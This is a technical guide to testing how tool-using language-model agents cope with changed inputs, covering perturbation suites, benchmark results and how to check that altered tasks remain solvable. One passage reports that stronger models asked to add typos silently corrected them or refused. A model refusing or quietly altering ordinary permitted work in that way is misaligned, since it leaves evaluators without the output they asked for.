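# Testing how tool-using language-model agents hold up when their inputs change

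## What a tool-using agent reads, and what counts as a harmless change

A tool-using agent is a large language model connected to external functions, such as a weather service, a customer database or a payment system. To use a function, the model writes text that names the function and its arguments. A surrounding program then runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with known correct answers. The main result is usually the share of tasks an agent solves.

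Benchmark tasks tend to have well-phrased requests, descriptive tool names, and tools that all work. Requests from real users and tools from software suppliers are less tidy, and an agent that solves a benchmark task can fail it after somebody rewords the request or renames a field. Robustness testing measures this drop in performance by deliberately changing inputs while keeping the correct action the same. This is the hard part, because many changes that look trivial alter what the agent should do or remove information it needs.

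### One task from request to answer

Suppose a user asks an agent, "What will the temperature be in Paris tomorrow, in Celsius?" The developer has given the agent one tool, `get_weather(city, date, unit)`. This is shorthand for the tool's schema, which tells the agent the tool's name, its description, and the names and types of its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps, and the Paris task goes through them as follows.

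The application sends the model the user's request and the schema. It must also supply today's date, say 7 October 2026, so that the model can work out which date "tomorrow" refers to. The model responds with a tool call, `get_weather(city="Paris", date="2026-10-08", unit="celsius")`. The application executes the call and sends the model a second request containing everything so far plus the weather service's record, such as `{"city": "Paris", "date": "2026-10-08", "temperature": 17, "unit": "celsius"}`. The model uses this record to write its answer, 17 °C. On a longer task, it may call another tool before answering, and the process repeats. The full record of one run (reasoning text, tool calls, returned results and final answer) is called its trajectory.

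The request, the schema and the returned record all reach the model as text. The schema looks like program code, but OpenAI explains that its system inserts function definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, where they take up space like any other text. The tool's result is typically a string in whatever format the developer chooses, and the model has to interpret it. A conventional program that expects `temperature` and receives `temp` will often stop with an error. A language model will usually carry on, so a change in any of these texts can alter the agent's behaviour without causing a visible failure. OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces calls to follow the schema, but a call that follows it can still contain the wrong city.

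Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put the same point formally in *AgentRobustBench*. The true state of the world includes what the user wants, how each tool really works and whether each service is up. The agent can't see this state directly. Its observation consists only of the prompt, the visible list of tools and the outputs so far. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that each observation enters the history on which all later decisions depend, so an early misreading can compound in later steps.

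Many agents add their own text to what they read. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write out intermediate reasoning before it acts or answers, such as a line working out that tomorrow is 8 October. ReAct is an agent format that alternates written reasoning, a tool call and the returned observation. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) treats the two as different scaffolds around the same model, since ReAct adds explicit fields for actions and observations to the sequence of thoughts. A reasoning mode is a trained setting in which the model reasons at length before answering, without any instruction to do so. In each case, the model conditions its next output on the reasoning, and OpenAI requires developers using its reasoning models to pass the reasoning items back along with the tool's output.

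### When a change is harmless

An input distribution shift is a difference between the inputs an agent received in training or testing and those it receives in use. Lv and colleagues sort these shifts for tool-using agents by what changes: the user's queries, the set of tools, the observations that tools return, or the whole domain, as when an agent trained on address look-ups has to handle medical registration. To imitate a shift under controlled conditions, an evaluator takes a benchmark task, called a seed task, and changes one of the agent's inputs. This change is called a perturbation. A perturbation suite consists of the seed tasks, their altered versions, the correct answers and the scoring rules.

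A perturbation is harmless if the correct action stays the same and the agent can still work it out from what it sees.

Two calls can be the same action even if they are written differently. If a supplier renames the weather tool, for example, the correct call has to use the new name. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a suite covering scheduling, travel booking, customer support and e-commerce, judges correctness by equivalent end states instead of similar wording, which seems right wherever a tool changes something in the world. For a look-up like the Paris task, a call is correct if it fetches the same fact.

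The other half of the condition is that the agent must still have enough evidence to use the tool correctly. OpenAI advises developers to ask whether an intern could use a function correctly given only what the model received, and this question works just as well for checking a perturbation. A tool with a meaningless name is still usable if it is described as returning forecasts. If the description is removed too, we learn very little about the agent when it fails.

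Several kinds of change don't meet the definition of harmless, and evaluators do well to keep them separate. One kind removes information the agent needs. If the request no longer names a city, the agent should ask for it or decline. Lv and colleagues test this by removing necessary conditions from queries, with human checks, and counting refusals. They also test a second kind, in which a tool keeps its familiar name but its new description forbids using it. The agent can read the description, so no information is missing, but the correct action has changed.

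Tool failures are harder to classify, because a failure may or may not leave the task solvable, depending on what else is available. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score resilience to timeouts and malformed responses separately from resilience to meaning-preserving changes such as reordered fields, new date formats and renamed parameters. In Lv and colleagues' sandbox, an error from one tool is recoverable if a redundant tool exists and fatal if none does. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused in only 12.2 percent of the fatal cases, and versions fine-tuned on successful demonstrations refused in at most 0.3 percent. An evaluator who pooled these fatal cases with reworded requests would mistake a tendency to answer even when the task can't be solved for sensitivity to wording.

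Rabanser and colleagues consider natural variation and incidental faults, but not deliberate attacks, such as an instruction that an outsider plants in a tool's output. An attacker searches for the text that does the most damage, so the failure rate on that text is a poor estimate of the failure rate under ordinary variation and faults.

Zhou and colleagues' results show how much a score depends on where these borders are drawn. They applied 22 types of perturbation to 199 seed tasks and tested 21 models. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 70.9 percent of the clean tasks. Its accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points when they introduced typos or paraphrased the request or the tool documentation, and by 15.7 points when they added distractor tools that were wrong for the task. It fell by 32.6 points with misleading tool names and descriptions, and by 27.6 points with a runtime error on the first call.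 The overall loss across altered tasks was about 21 points, which matches none of the four groups. A suite of only typos and paraphrases would have made the model look almost unaffected, and the 4.9-point fall, with a margin of about 7 points either way, is not distinguishable from zero.

Some of these losses also reflect worse on the agent than others. After a runtime error, the scoring rule of Zhou and colleagues gives full credit for retrying with the correct tool and none for giving up, even if the error was a refused authorisation. That is defensible in a benchmark of transient faults, but a bank might well prefer an agent that stops and reports the problem, so anyone reading the score needs to know which behaviour counted as correct.

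### Capability, robustness and consistency

Even when every change in a test suite is harmless, one number cannot describe an agent's capability, robustness and consistency. The clean score measures capability as the share of seed tasks the agent solves without perturbation. An agent is robust if its score on altered tasks is only slightly lower than its clean score, and consistent if it gives the same answer each time.

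Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 seed tasks, and after a harmless change to each it again solves 80, but the 20 failures are now on different tasks. The drop in score is zero, even though the agent has changed its answer on at least 40 tasks. A weaker agent might solve the same 50 tasks both times and repeat its wrong answers on the other 50. Its drop is also zero, but its answers are completely consistent. Someone who can check and filter the answers may prefer the first agent, while someone who has to know in advance which tasks to keep away from the agent may prefer the second.

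Researchers use "consistency" in two senses. Rabanser and colleagues run an identical task several times and check whether the outcome repeats, whether the agent takes a similar path and whether the cost stays stable. Zhang and Guo compare the agent's answer to an altered question with its answer to the original, whether or not the original answer was correct. Their inconsistency rate is the share of altered tasks on which the two answers differ. An agent whose answers vary when a request is repeated will also vary when it is reworded, so the inconsistency rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator has also rerun the original tasks unchanged.

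Repeated runs matter for the clean score too, because success on a single attempt overestimates reliability by 20 to 40 percent, according to *ReliabilityBench*. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their composite measure of reliability includes consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

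### Where the tests came from

Software engineers have long had to test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. One method, metamorphic testing, changes the input and checks whether the output stays the same or moves in an expected direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models under the name CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect a prediction, and every changed prediction counts as a failure. In one such test, swapping one place name for another changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment classifier in 20.8 percent of cases. Directional tests make changes that should push the prediction one way. For example, adding an insult to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. An invariance test needs no answer key because it compares predictions with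 one another, and the inconsistency rate works on the same principle.

In 2023 researchers turned to the prompt, the instruction that a user or developer writes for a general-purpose model. For *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) produced 4,788 altered prompts by changing characters, swapping words, appending irrelevant sentences and imitating the English of non-native speakers. The paper first circulated as PromptBench, a name later used for a broader software library (*PromptBench*, 2023). Word swaps did the most harm, with average drop rates of 31 and 33 percent for the two methods used (the paper's introduction gives 39 percent). Zhu and colleagues wanted to simulate ordinary slips, but they adapted attack algorithms that search for changes that make a model fail, and they call both kinds of prompt "adversarial". The percentages are therefore closer to a worst case than to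 the effect of ordinary slips.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts without changing the wording. They changed the capitalisation, separators and spacing around labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", using a hand-written grammar that defined which formats were equivalent. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by 76 points between formats. The median spread was 7.5 points, with ten formats sampled per task. Their lasting contribution is probably the finding that a change of format can reverse which model scores higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14 percent of the time. They recommended reporting a range over plausible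 formats instead of a single score.

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to tools. It took 105 user queries and 568 tools and changed the names of tools and arguments at several levels of severity. Severity here means the strength of a perturbation, set by a rule before any model runs. In the paper's opening example, a tool called "Get_Weather" becomes "ABC". The lightest level garbles a few characters, the next reverses names or replaces them with random strings, and the heaviest shuffles names among tools. A last setting combines changes to tools and arguments. In that setting, GPT-4 chose the right tool in 58.10 percent of cases, compared with 80.00 percent on clean input.

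People's scores on the same tasks fell only from 88.57 to 85.71 percent. This human baseline is the most useful part of the design because it is direct evidence that the right tool could still be identified. Some of the heavier perturbations are not harmless, though, because they add a mandatory argument, which changes the right call but not the right tool. The tool-selection scores are therefore cleaner evidence of fragility than the later scores for arguments. Difficulty also does not rise steadily from one level to the next. GPT-4 did better with reversed and random names (84.29 percent) than with the originals.

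Since then, test suites have covered more of the agent's loop. According to Zhou and colleagues, ToolSandbox (2025) added distractor tools. They tie each of their own perturbation types to a reported bug in agent software or a peer-reviewed study. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) contains 15,456 altered instances and tracks the stage at which a failure begins. Agents that succeeded often on unaltered inputs lost the most when the tool's output changed, which RoTBench did not test because it altered only the names and arguments of tools. ToolRobustBench's tools are deterministic and run locally, so its absolute success rates may not carry over to live services, which have rate limits, authentication and side effects.

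## Choosing which inputs to change

The first step in building a perturbation suite is to decide which inputs to change. Even the small weather agent has several. The user writes the request, the developer writes the standing instructions, the tool's supplier writes the schema, and the weather service returns the record. These texts change for different reasons and different people can fix them, so a drop in the score is far more useful if we know which text caused it. For example, if an agent has trouble with a renamed tool, its developer can put the old name in the description, but the developer can't do much to stop users from making typos.

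Agents that do longer jobs often have more kinds of input. A customer-service agent may work from a refund policy, a summary of last week's conversation and its own saved notes, and any of these can be out of date.

### Three classifications

Three suites published in 2026 divide these inputs in different ways. AgentRobustBench (Zhou and colleagues), called RobustBench-TC in an earlier version, bases its groups on a standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its world. Its 22 types of change are grouped by four parts of the model that can differ between a test and real use: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, the reward for an action, and how the world responds (the transition). In that order, four types alter the wording of requests and tool documentation, six add tools to the list, six alter the information that helps an agent choose between similar tools,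 and six return an error from the first tool call.

*ToolRobustBench* groups its changes into four families, with 14 subtypes, that follow the order of a single tool call. The families alter the tool's interface, the user's intent as expressed in the request, the returned output, and the runtime (the state of the service during the call). This order helps diagnose failures, because a change to the interface should cause trouble when the agent selects a tool, while a change to the returned output can cause trouble only after the call.

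*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines 12 families of input changes by combining four targets with three kinds of fault. The targets are the user's request, the procedures that govern the task, the context carried over from earlier interaction, and the tool contract, which is roughly the schema plus the declared fields of the tool's results. The information in each target can be missing, redundant or incorrect. In a coding task, for example, the three changes to the procedures omit a required approval, leave an obsolete review process beside the current one, or replace "test before merge" with "merge before test".

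| | Zhou and colleagues | *ToolRobustBench* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | May 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| User's request | Typos, paraphrases | Indirect wording, missing details, distraction, conflicting instructions | Missing, redundant or incorrect details |
| Written procedures | None | None | Missing, redundant or incorrect steps |
| Carried-over context | None | None | Missing, redundant or incorrect facts |
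| Tool schemas and tool list | Paraphrased descriptions, duplicate or similar tools, misleading costs and speeds | New names, vaguer descriptions, similar neighbouring tools | Missing, redundant or incorrect tools and fields |
| Returned data | None beyond the errors below | New structure, lost evidence, wrong values, competing answers | None |
| Runtime errors | Six errors, always on the first call | Outages, conflicting attempts, vague error reports | None |
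| Total | 22 types in 4 groups | 14 subtypes in 4 families | 12 families |
| Seed tasks | 199 single-turn tasks from five benchmarks | 48 single-step tasks with 16 local tools | 50 long tasks from two benchmarks |

The cases these tests omit deserve as much attention as the ones they cover. A developer whose agent follows a long policy manual would learn little from the two earlier suites, and the grid of Xu and colleagues does not include a search engine that returns stale results.

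The names of the groups can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues use "observation" for changes to the wording of the request or the tool documentation, while *ToolRobustBench* uses it for changes to the data that a tool returns. Zhou and colleagues find their observation group the mildest of four, and *ToolRobustBench* finds its observation family the hardest. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different inputs.

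"Reward" is a worse label. Zhou and colleagues use it for text about a tool's cost or response time, because in a deployed system the value of a call may also depend on those factors. But in reinforcement learning, the reward is the score an agent receives for an action, so a reader might wrongly suppose that a reward perturbation changes the scoring. "Misleading tool metadata" would be a plainer label. In the typical failure they describe, the model picks a tool whose name suggests efficiency although its description lists a higher cost.

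Some of these types change two inputs at once. In one example, the user wants to add a lunch with friends to an agenda. The altered task includes a second tool, `AddAgenda_1`, and a new sentence in the request asking for "a cost-effective option". If the agent now fails, it may have misread the metadata or mishandled the extra requirement, and the score doesn't show which. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only one target to change per task.

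Their own grid has a different difficulty because a cell may require an input that the seed tasks don't have. One of their two benchmarks, APEX-Agents, consists of professional work in banking, consulting and law and includes no earlier conversations. A language model therefore has to invent one before it can remove a fact from it. Anyone who copies this method should also run the agent with the invented conversation intact. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the missing fact with that of a longer prompt.

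### Sorting the types by harmlessness

None of the three classifications separates harmless changes from harmful ones, so the evaluator has to check each type against the definition. Paraphrases of the request or the tool documentation are harmless if they are accurate. Typos are harmless if they don't affect the names and numbers the tool needs. Renamed tools are harmless if they keep their descriptions. *ToolRobustBench* replaces a tool's name first with a readable alias, then with a partly opaque identifier, and finally with what looks like an internal code. Renaming keys, reordering fields or changing the nesting in returned records is also harmless because the values are all still there, although a record with two temperatures needs keys that tell them apart.

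Adding redundant material usually doesn't change what the user wants. Xu and colleagues, for example, add unrelated threads to the conversation or at least 300 words of backstory to the request. But in the distraction subtype of *ToolRobustBench*, the added material can be a secondary goal. A user who mentions two goals may well want both, so an agent that pursues the second one hasn't obviously made a mistake.

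A request that lacks a detail the agent can't find elsewhere doesn't qualify as a paraphrase. Xu and colleagues attach an explicit note to such tasks that requires the agent to ask for the detail, which a simulated user then supplies. This is a good test of whether an agent asks, but its results belong in a separate column from the paraphrase results.

Whether information is missing depends on everything the agent can reach, not just on the edited text, and one of the paper's cases shows how easily an evaluator can get this wrong. The task is to calculate the value a company gains by buying a smaller one, which is (X − Y) × Z, where X is the buyer's market value as a multiple of its earnings, Y is the multiple it pays, and Z is the target's earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = 466 million dollars, the answer is 5,871.6 million dollars. The perturbation deletes X from the notes carried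 over from the earlier conversation, and the paper's description of the method treats the answer as out of reach until the agent asks. However, the case study in the appendix mentions that X still appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open. The agent could therefore have solved the task by reading the deck, so the change was harmless by the definition used here.

Removing evidence from returned data also fails as a type of change, but not in every instance. In *ToolRobustBench*, a person judged 60 of these tasks from the altered tool output alone. The answer was at least partly recoverable in all 20 cases at the lightest severity, 14 of 20 at the middle severity, and 7 of 20 at the heaviest. These counts are generous because they include partly recoverable answers, and an agent gets no credit for part of an answer. The lightest changes may be close to harmless while most of the heaviest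 aren't, so an average over the three severities is hard to interpret. It makes more sense to sort changes by type and severity together than by type alone.

False information is the harshest kind of change, because an agent may have no way to detect it. Suppose the weather service returns 27 degrees and the answer key still lists 17. If the agent has no second source, reporting 27 is reasonable. False tool descriptions cause the same problem. In one task, Xu and colleagues rewrite the description of a file-reading tool so that it lists only certain file types as supported, while the tool itself works as before. An agent that believes the description will avoid the tool, and it has no particular reason to doubt the description. Changes like these test whether an agent checks what it reads. That can matter a great deal in practice, but a failure here doesn't mean that the agent is sensitive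 to irrelevant changes.

*AgentPerturb* uses the label "incorrect" both for changes an agent can recover from and for changes it can't. The paper defines the label as replacing valid information with false, inconsistent or incompatible content, and one example changes the target branch of a coding request from `main` to `release`. An agent that obeys the altered request will work on the wrong branch, and nothing in the request reveals the error. But the model that generates the changes is instructed to make a much milder kind, a slip of spelling, naming or configuration that leaves the true answer the same and that the agent can recover from. Most of the resulting instances should be harmless or nearly so, which a reader wouldn't expect from the label alone.

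Changes that add duplicate tools also need careful checking. Zhou and colleagues add a second tool with the same name as the correct one in five of their types of change. When the added tool has no description and no arguments, the agent can tell which one is usable. In another version, the added tool has the correct description but the wrong arguments, so the two tools differ only in their argument names and nothing marks either as the correct one. A careful person might guess from how sensible the arguments look, but this is weak evidence.

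The two types that abbreviate the correct tool's name raise a similar doubt. In the published example, a user asks about a gene mutation. The list contains both the original `mutation_type.find` and the abbreviated `mut_type.find`, but only the abbreviated one counts as correct. Unlike the agenda example, the request expresses no preference for a cheap or fast tool. The example prints only the tools' names, so the descriptions may explain why the original is wrong, but judging by the names, it seems a perfectly good choice. None of the 21 models scores above 22 percent on either type, roughly as expected if the right answer were often impossible to identify. An evaluator who wants to reuse these types should read a few dozen full instances first.

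Tests that introduce runtime errors need their own answer key. *ToolRobustBench* scores four judgments the agent makes after a fault: what state the call ended in, whether to retry it, what kind of failure occurred, and which result to keep. This seems better than a single score for success.

A type of input change that doesn't meet the definition of harmless can still be included in the suite, but its results should be reported under the behaviour it tests, such as asking, declining, checking a second source or retrying. The headline drop in performance should be calculated only from the harmless types.

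### Choosing changes that happen in use

A classification of input changes may include some that never occur. *ToolRobustBench* derives its subtypes from the stages of a tool call, and Xu and colleagues derive theirs from the grid. Both methods cover the possible changes well, but neither shows that a given change occurs in practice.

Zhou and colleagues do better because they tie their types of input change to reported failures, mostly GitHub issues (public bug reports on software projects). In one issue, a typo in a user's request ended up in the name of the tool the model tried to call, and the software crashed. In another, the request "summarise the document" led the model to choose a search tool, `vector_doc`, instead of `list_doc`, until developers edited the descriptions. In a third, the documentation for a log-search tool gave "1h ago" as a default time, but the tool's parser couldn't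 read that value when agents sent it.

They also audited this evidence by fetching every issue again, checking that it matched its type, and replacing two that didn't. One of the two had been filed under paraphrased tool descriptions but was about a bug in an evaluation's scoring program. They acknowledge that four of the 22 types have no exactly matching issue. For those, they rely on related issues and on a 2025 study by Faghih and colleagues, in which rewording a tool's description changed how often models used it by up to a factor of ten.

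This is more than most suites offer, and it gives an evaluator a list of real incidents to start from. However, the incidents often match the benchmark's changes only loosely. All five same-name types rest on a single issue, in which two servers registered tools under one name and OpenAI's agent software hung. That shows that duplicate names occur, but not that a model confuses the two tools. The evidence for server errors is a report that vLLM, a program that runs language models, disconnected during a benchmark, so the fault lay with the model's server and not with a tool. The issue behind the authorisation error describes a missing header in the request, so the retry that the benchmark rewards would not have helped.

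An issue also shows only that something happened, not how often. To estimate frequency, an evaluator needs a sample of logged requests, calls and results from the deployed agent. A change that causes a smaller drop can matter more if it is more common. Taken at face value, o4-mini's losses in the previous section are 4.9 points when wording changes and 27.6 points when the first tool call fails. Zhou and colleagues inject the error into every task, so the larger figure is the loss given that an error occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of real requests have wording as untidy as the altered ones and that one task in a hundred meets such an error. The expected loss in use is then 0.20 × 4.9, or about 1 point, from wording, and 0.01 × 27.6, or about 0.3 points, from errors.

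Bug reports are probably biased too, toward failures that are easy to notice. Developers file them when software crashes or hangs, as several of the cited reports show. If a model picks the second-best tool, developers won't know to report it unless someone checks the answer. A random sample of traffic can include these errors even if nobody noticed them.

Traffic also has weaknesses, which rule it out for some deployments. A new product has no traffic. Logs contain private data, and they don't show what the correct action was, so people have to work that out. Random samples can easily miss rare failures, including serious ones such as sending money to the wrong account. If a fault affects one task in 1,000, a random sample of 300 tasks has only a 26 percent chance of containing it, and it takes about 3,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95 percent.

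Tool changes don't occur at a steady rate the way typos do. A supplier may keep a field name for three years and then rename it, which affects every call from that day on. A rate estimated from earlier traffic would be zero. Release notes, deprecation notices and the supplier's issue tracker are better guides to these changes. It therefore seems best to use traffic mainly for what users write and how often services fail, and to use reported failures for tools and for anything rare but serious.

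Some reported failures fit none of the usual types. Zhou and colleagues list eight that they left out of the suite, with issue reports attached. These include a tool that reports success without doing anything, a tool that returns an old cached copy, a call that fails because an earlier step never ran, and a conversation so long that it crowds out the information the agent needs. For an agent that makes bookings, payments or edits, a false report of success might be worth testing before most paraphrases.

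### A procedure for one deployment

For example, an online shop might have a support agent that looks up orders, reads a returns policy and issues refunds. The shop's owner could choose the types as follows.

1. List every text that reaches the model, with its author and the ways it changes. Here that means customers' messages, the policy, the summary of earlier chats, the schemas of the order and payment tools, the records those tools return, and their error messages.

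2. For each text, collect changes that have really happened. Start with a random sample of logs, then read the suppliers' release notes and bug reports, and only then look through the published suites for gaps. The shop might find misspelt product names, a policy document with last year's rules still in it, and a payment service that renamed `amount` to `total`.

3. Write down the correct action for each candidate before running any model. If it is the same as for the original task and the agent has what it needs, the change goes into the harmless set. The renamed field probably belongs there. A message that omits the order number doesn't, unless the agent can look the order up from the customer's account, and it goes into a set that tests asking.

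4. Estimate how often each change occurs and what an error would cost. Keep the common ones and the expensive ones. A duplicate refund after a timeout earns its place even if it happens twice a year.

5. Check that the seed tasks can carry the change. Zhou and colleagues had to skip 12 of their types for one of their five source benchmarks, because its tasks had no single correct tool to set against a distractor. If no seed task uses the returns policy, the shop needs new seed tasks before it can test changes to the policy.

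6. Cut the list to what the budget allows, and cover each important input once before adding a second type to any of them. Xu and colleagues found that changes to the same target tended to hurt the same tasks slightly more than changes of the same type did (average correlations of 0.45 and 0.37), which gives weak support to spreading types across inputs. Their full grid also shows the price of completeness. It took 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark, and they could report only 25 of the 79 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across several applications, because the rest did not finish the whole set within their computing budget.

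7. Fix the list, and the split between harmless and other types, before looking at any model's results. It is tempting to decide that a change was unfair after a favourite model has failed on it.

The list of inputs to change will need revising when a supplier announces a new version or the logs start to look different. Reusing another deployment's list is risky even if the agent is the same. Xu and colleagues found that changes to procedures did the most damage on one benchmark, while changes to the user's request did the most on the other.

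## Making the altered tasks and checking that they are still solvable

The evaluator turns a list of changes into a perturbation suite by selecting seed tasks, changing one input in each, setting the severity, checking that the correct action is the same and that the altered task runs, and storing it with its original. Producing the text is cheap; Zhou and colleagues spent less than 10 dollars on model-written edits for a suite with 3,522 altered tasks. Checking takes far more work, but it matters because agents that act correctly are marked wrong if an altered task's answer key is outdated.

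### Seed tasks with one answer

A seed task needs one correct answer that a program can verify. The Paris task doesn't have one yet, because the weather and the meaning of "tomorrow" change daily. The evaluator has to fix the date at 7 October 2026 and replace the live weather service with a stand-in that always returns the same record for the same call. *ToolRobustBench* has 40 such stand-ins. Its software also runs the correct call for every candidate task and keeps the task only if the call returns the expected result, which removes tasks whose answer key was wrong from the start.

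The task must also have only one correct answer, which sometimes depends on a few words in the request. One seed task in *ToolRobustBench* asks for the way from a hotel to an expo by metro, "not just the time". Those four words rule out a similar tool that only estimates travel times. A paraphrase that dropped them would still seem faithful, but either tool would then be a defensible choice. Marking such words when selecting the seed task helps ensure that later steps keep them.

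### The Paris task in altered form

The table shows the Paris task with four harmless changes and one faulty paraphrase.

| Version | What the agent sees | Correct call | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed task | "What will the temperature be in Paris tomorrow, in Celsius?" | `get_weather(city="Paris", date="2026-10-08", unit="celsius")` | 17 °C |
| Typo | "What will the temprature be in Paris tomorow, in Celsius?" | Same | 17 °C |
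| Paraphrase | "Please give me tomorrow's temperature for Paris in Celsius." | Same | 17 °C |
| Renamed tool | The tool appears as `wx_lookup`, with its old description and arguments | `wx_lookup` with the same arguments | 17 °C |
| Renamed return field | The record contains `"temp": 17` instead of `"temperature": 17` | Same | 17 °C |
| Faulty paraphrase | "What temperature change will Paris see tomorrow, in Celsius?" | Two calls, one for each day | The difference between the two days |

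The typos don't change the city or the unit, and "tomorow" is still easy to read. Misspelling "Paris" as "Pairs" would test something different, because the agent has to copy the city into its call. Renaming the tool also requires adding the new name to the answer key and connecting it to the old function in the surrounding program, neither of which the agent sees. Without both changes, a correct call will fail.

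The renamed return field is harmless because 17 is still the only number in the record that could be a temperature. However, if the tool's description lists a field called `temperature`, it no longer matches the record. This mismatch may also occur in practice, when a supplier changes a service without updating the documentation, but the evaluator should know whether the task includes it.

The error in the faulty paraphrase is easy to miss because the wording sounds natural. If Paris is at 15 °C on 7 October, the right answer is a rise of 2 degrees, but the answer key still contains 17. Agents therefore fail this task if they read the request carefully and pass if they skim it.

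### Rules, model-written edits and interception

Evaluators make such changes mainly by writing a rule, asking a language model for an edit, or intercepting the exchange between agent and tool while the agent runs.

A rule is a short program that edits text in a fixed way. It works well for renaming tools, reordering fields and adding duplicates, and anyone can repeat it exactly. Zhang and Guo derive the random choices in their rules from the text of each question, so a second run produces the same altered questions. But because a rule edits text without regard to meaning, one that swaps neighbouring letters will eventually misspell a name such as "Paris", and one that reorders sentences can move a pronoun ahead of the noun it refers to.

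Rules for altering tasks can also change more than their author intended. When Zhou and colleagues add a tool with misleading metadata, their published examples also show the other tools in a new order. In one example, `ModifyAlarm` moves from the top of the list to the bottom. If a model tends to choose tools near the top, part of the measured drop in performance comes from the reordering. Running the seed task with the reordered list and no added tool would separate the two effects.

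When thousands of tasks need paraphrasing, a language model usually writes the paraphrases. Its typical mistake is to do more or less than the instructions ask. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini for most of their model-written edits, but used the older gpt-4o-mini to add typos, because stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add them.

The weaker model didn't follow its instructions fully either. The prompt specified two to four typos and no changes to proper nouns or technical terms. One published request has five typos, and another has "Polymorphism" misspelled in the name of a genetic marker. In a third, the names in a hospital booking became "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", so it isn't clear whether the agent should copy or correct them. A rule-based program with lists of common misspellings and protected words seems better for adding typos, since it can count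 the errors and leave names alone.

The purpose stated in the prompt also affects the edits. Xu and colleagues tell their generating model to write so that a careless agent follows the altered text while a careful one notices that something is wrong. They also forbid words such as "fake" and "benchmark", and phrases such as "double-check", that would reveal the change. The ban is worth copying, but the stated purpose doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to estimate the effect of ordinary variation, because it asks for text that misleads. That evaluator would do better to ask for the request as a hurried customer would write it.

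Interception is the only method that can change what a tool returns during a run. In the Paris task, a small program between the agent and the weather service renames `temperature` to `temp` before passing the record on. Zhou and colleagues create their runtime errors this way, by replacing the first tool result with a fixed message such as a timeout notice. Fixed messages make the test repeatable, and failing the first call every time puts the error at the same point for every model.

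A change to a tool's response reaches only agents that call a tool. An agent that guesses the weather from memory never sees the renamed field, so the evaluator should record whether the change was delivered. If the altered response is a fixed message, such as a timeout, an agent that picked the wrong tool receives the same message as one that picked the right tool, and it may wrongly conclude that its choice was fine. For tools that book or pay, the evaluator must also decide whether the action went through before the timeout, and keep the simulated database consistent with that decision. It also makes sense to run the unaltered seed task through the interception program to check that the program itself doesn't change the score.

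### Setting severity

Many changes can be made at several levels of severity. The weather tool could be named `weather_lookup`, `wx_lookup` or `svc_0417`, and most people would find each name less helpful than the one before. If evaluators set the severity by rule before any model runs, they can't call a change "heavy" simply because a model did badly on it.

*ToolRobustBench* has the most explicit procedure. It gives each editing operation a strength score based on how much information the operation degrades, so renaming a tool `weather_lookup` would score low and renaming it `svc_0417` would score high. For changes to requests, returned data and runtime behaviour, an altered task's score is the sum of its operations' scores. For changes to the tool's interface, the score combines this sum with measurements of the edited text: how much the name has changed, how much of the description's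 wording remains, whether familiar aliases were removed, and how similar the neighbouring tools are.

Light tasks use a single weak operation. Medium tasks use a stronger one, or the light one with an amplifier, an extra operation that makes the change harder to handle. Heavy tasks use the strongest operation, often the medium version with amplifiers added. Before any evaluation, the software checks that the scores rise from light to medium to heavy, that the light score is above zero, and that each task contains only the kind of change named in its label. If a check fails, it stops without producing any tasks.

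These checks guarantee only that the designers' own scores are in the right order, not that the tasks get harder for a model in that order. Averaged over all kinds of change, success fell steadily, from 97.9 percent on clean tasks to 86.9, 72.4 and 49.1 percent at the three levels. Within single kinds of change it sometimes didn't, because a stronger fault can be easier to recognise. For example, an agent can easily tell that a weather service has failed if the service reports that it is unavailable. But if the service returns one fresh record and one stale record without labelling them, the agent may well choose the wrong one, even though this fault seems milder.

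A level such as "heavy" does not mean the same difficulty for every kind of change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93.1 percent of cases with heavy interface changes, but in only 41.7 percent with heavy changes to returned data. An average over all heavy tasks therefore depends on which kinds of change the suite contains.

Edit distance is a less subjective measure. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, usually divided by the text's length. Zhang and Guo use it to compare different types of change at similar strength. Their paraphrases had an average distance of 0.480 and their inserted irrelevant sentences 0.485, while new formatting scored 0.078. Edit distance is a poor measure of difficulty, since a complete rewrite and an added remark come out almost equal. It also can't detect a change of meaning. Replacing "tomorrow"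 with "today" in the Paris request changes the answer, but gives a distance of about 0.1, far less than a good paraphrase does.

Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they grouped edits to tool schemas by size. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the score of Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 points, while removing a whole tool lowered it by 5.3. The exact figures mean little because each group had only 19 tasks and the tasks differed between groups. Still, they are a good reason to report results separately for each edit size instead of assuming that larger edits are harder.

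### Checking that the answer is the same

A program can check part of this. When Zhang and Guo reorder or reformat a question, their software verifies that every number, unit, currency symbol, question word and question mark is still there. This test is sensible for layout changes but would be nearly useless for paraphrases. It would reject the good Paris paraphrase, which isn't phrased as a question, and accept the faulty one, which keeps "what", "Celsius" and the question mark.

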